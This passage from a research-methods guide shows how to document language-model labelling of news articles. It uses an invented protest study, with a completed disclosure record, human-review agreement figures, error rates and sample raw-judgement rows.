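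This is a good reason to ask for a short record and the raw judgements rather than a longer form. The reviewing software can do most of the recording automatically if it saves every answer with the reviewer's code and the time. Journals could then audit a few papers at random. If one paper in ten had a seriously inaccurate record, an audit of 30 papers would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such paper.

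Desai and colleagues want journals to require this kind of disclosure, just as readers already expect survey researchers to report their questions and sampling methods. Journals can enforce it more easily than people who write checklists can, because a journal can refuse to publish a paper until the record is complete.

### A completed record for the protest study

The record below is for the invented protest study. The team checked 100 articles from each group of years and found errors at the rates used earlier.

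| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Label 10,000 articles "protest" or "no protest" to compare election years with other years |
| Model | ExampleLM 3 (an invented name), version of 14 September 2026, through the provider's programming interface on 20 and 21 October, with default settings, no memory and a separate request for each article |
| Prompt | Version 4, full text in the archive. The team tested earlier versions on 60 articles outside the sample and made no changes after 12 October |
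| Unusable replies | 12 articles received no valid label on the first run, and all 12 received one on the second |
| Codebook | Version 2, full text in the archive. One-person vigils count as protests. Strikes count only if there is a public gathering. Campaign rallies do not count |
| Selection | 100 random articles from each group of 5,000, so every article had a 2 percent chance. The team chose this number to fit its budget and did no power analysis |
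| Reviewers | Two paid students, who scored 55 and 57 out of 60 on the qualification test, and a political scientist from another university |
| Interests | None of the three knew the hypothesis, and no author labelled articles. The model's provider gave the team free use worth $400 |
| What reviewers saw | The text of each article without its date or newspaper. They could not see the model's label or each other's labels. The team told them not to use language models but did not supervise them |
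| Time | About three hours per student |
| Agreement | The students gave the same label to 184 of 200 articles (92 percent, kappa 0.79) before any discussion |
| Adjudication | The political scientist settled the 16 disagreements, 7 of them as protests, then reread a random 60 of the other 184 articles and changed none |
| Errors found | 18 of the model's 200 labels were wrong (9 percent, 95 percent interval 5.8 to 13.8). Election years: 9 false protests and 2 missed. Other years: 5 false protests and 2 missed |
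| Effect on the finding | The difference between the groups fell from 4 points to 0, with an interval of about 8 points either way |
| Raw judgements | One file in a public archive, with the analysis code. Copyright prevents the team from sharing the articles, so the file gives their archive numbers |

Some of the most useful entries in a record are those that show the study's weaknesses. The budget limited the sample and left a wide interval, so the paper should call the result inconclusive rather than report no difference. The political scientist's check is also limited, since up to 5 percent of the labels the students agreed on could still be wrong.

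The raw file keeps each person's first answer as well as the final label. Three of its rows might look like this:

| Article | Years | Model | Student 1 | Student 2 | Political scientist | Reason for final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | Election | Protest | No protest | No protest | Did not read | Campaign rally |
| 2093 | Election | Protest | Protest | No protest | No protest | Campaign rally |
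| 7756 | Other | No protest | Protest | Protest | Protest | One-person vigil |

Another researcher may think that campaign rallies should count as protests. Suppose the file shows that rallies account for 7 of the 9 false protests in election years and 2 of the 5 in other years, and that the model labelled every rally in the sample "protest". If rallies count, all nine rally labels become correct. The corrected shares are then 32 percent in election years and 27 percent in other years, so the difference changes from 0 to 5 points, with an interval from about −1 to 11. The other researcher can calculate this without relabelling any articles, because the file gives a reason for every final label.
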